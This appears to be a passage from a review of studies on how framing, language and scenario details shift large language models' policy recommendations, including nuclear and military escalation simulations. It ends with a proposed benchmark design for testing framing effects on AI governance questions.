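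The study covers variation in language and instructions well. Changing the language alone typically moved a model's coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. But the researchers translated the 62 statements without otherwise rewording them, so the results don't show how much a model's view depends on a policy's phrasing. In a separate English experiment, having the models write a free answer before choosing an option systematically changed their coordinates. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two procedures, but the result is a reason not to assume that framing effects on multiple-choice answers carry over to written advice.

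### When the frame changes the facts

*When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (2026), a preprint, reports framing effects on advice to organisations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each responded to 5,000 short cases built from combinations of six features. Scarce resources raised the share of answers that endorsed the proposed action by 12.0 percentage points. Severe possible outcomes lowered it by 11.3 points, and an emphasis on fair procedure by 10.1.

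Scarcity and severity are facts about the decision, like the number of incidents or the cost of the rule in the licensing example. A manager should be more cautious when an action could cause serious harm, and may have fewer alternatives when money is short. The preprint treats its results as evidence of a weakness in the models, but most of those results could equally be evidence that the models responded to relevant facts. The effects of urgency or transparency requirements are harder to classify, since a deadline may or may not change the best choice.

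The preprint also compares its effects with classic framing research. It reports Tversky and Kahneman's effect as 22 points, but the gap in their disease problem was 50 points.

The preprint collected 15,000 answers, one from each of three models for each of 5,000 cases. That is enough to estimate an average effect, but without repeated runs it cannot show how often the features would change a particular recommendation. The preprint did include a baseline for its human readers. Experts compared pairs of responses, including control pairs, and detected a difference in 48.9% of pairs after subtracting a false-positive rate of 18.3%. A similar baseline for the models would have made the rest of the study easier to interpret.

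Elbaum and Panter found that asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. They intended this as a safeguard, and it worked in their simulation, but it also gave the model a goal that the original prompt did not have. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%, or about half a point. Baseline scores ranged from about 1 to 12, so ten simulations are too few to distinguish that cut from chance.

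Changing the state that a model advises also changes the facts of the scenario. In the nuclear benchmark, the average share of nuclear answers was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, a far larger gap than the added sentences produced. Jensen and colleagues don't call this gap bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

### What a test on AI governance would need

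None of these studies covers AI regulation. The table shows how their designs would help test for framing effects on questions like the licensing rule.

| Test | Answers per prompt | Wordings of each frame | Same facts in both frames? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military crisis | 20 at temperature 1 | No frames; 20 rewordings with one greedy answer each | – |
| Nuclear policy | 5, with options reordered | 1 per prompt | No, one sentence adds a threat to survival |
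| Survival vote | 20 | 1 | Nearly, but one prompt leaves a fact implicit |
| Moral dilemmas | 30 | 1 per dilemma | Yes, for "should" and "should not" |
| Political questionnaire | Probabilities read directly | No frames; 300 prompt combinations | – |
| Organizational ethics | 1 | No same-facts frames | No |

The nuclear benchmark is the closest one to adapt. Its scenarios come from experts, its options are fixed, and its unit of analysis is the scenario, so a result can apply to more than one policy. A version for AI governance could cover licensing, incident reporting, liability, the release of open models and limits on computing power. Instead of the added sentences, each scenario would need two frames that state the same numbers, with several wordings of each frame written for that scenario.

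The answer options would need more care than in the nuclear test. Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. In arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. Policy advisers often want to attach conditions to a licensing rule too. If the only options are "adopt" and "reject", a frame that leads the model to recommend conditions may look like one that turns it against the rule. Including "adopt with conditions" alongside "uncertain" would separate the two effects.

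Naming a real jurisdiction can lead a model to use knowledge from outside the scenario. When the nuclear test made China the decision-maker, 25% of the responses in the "None of the above" check mentioned China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Similarly, a governance prompt that names a real legislature might lead a model to consider laws that the scenario doesn't mention. Invented jurisdictions would keep the facts fixed, and a separate set of prompts could vary the real jurisdiction.

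AI governance also differs from nuclear policy because its rules would bind the companies that make the models. A test should therefore include models from several developers. It could also vary whether a scenario names a developer, as long as the analysis treats the name as a change in the facts rather than the framing.

A test with 30 scenarios, two frames, four wordings per frame and ten answers per wording would need 2,400 calls per model, compared with 47,570 in the nuclear benchmark. It would have 80% power to detect an average framing effect of about eight points if the variances matched those in the invented licensing data. Writing and checking the 240 framing sentences would probably cost more than the calls. A smaller set of free-text answers, coded by people who can't see the prompt, would show whether the effect also appears in ordinary written advice.
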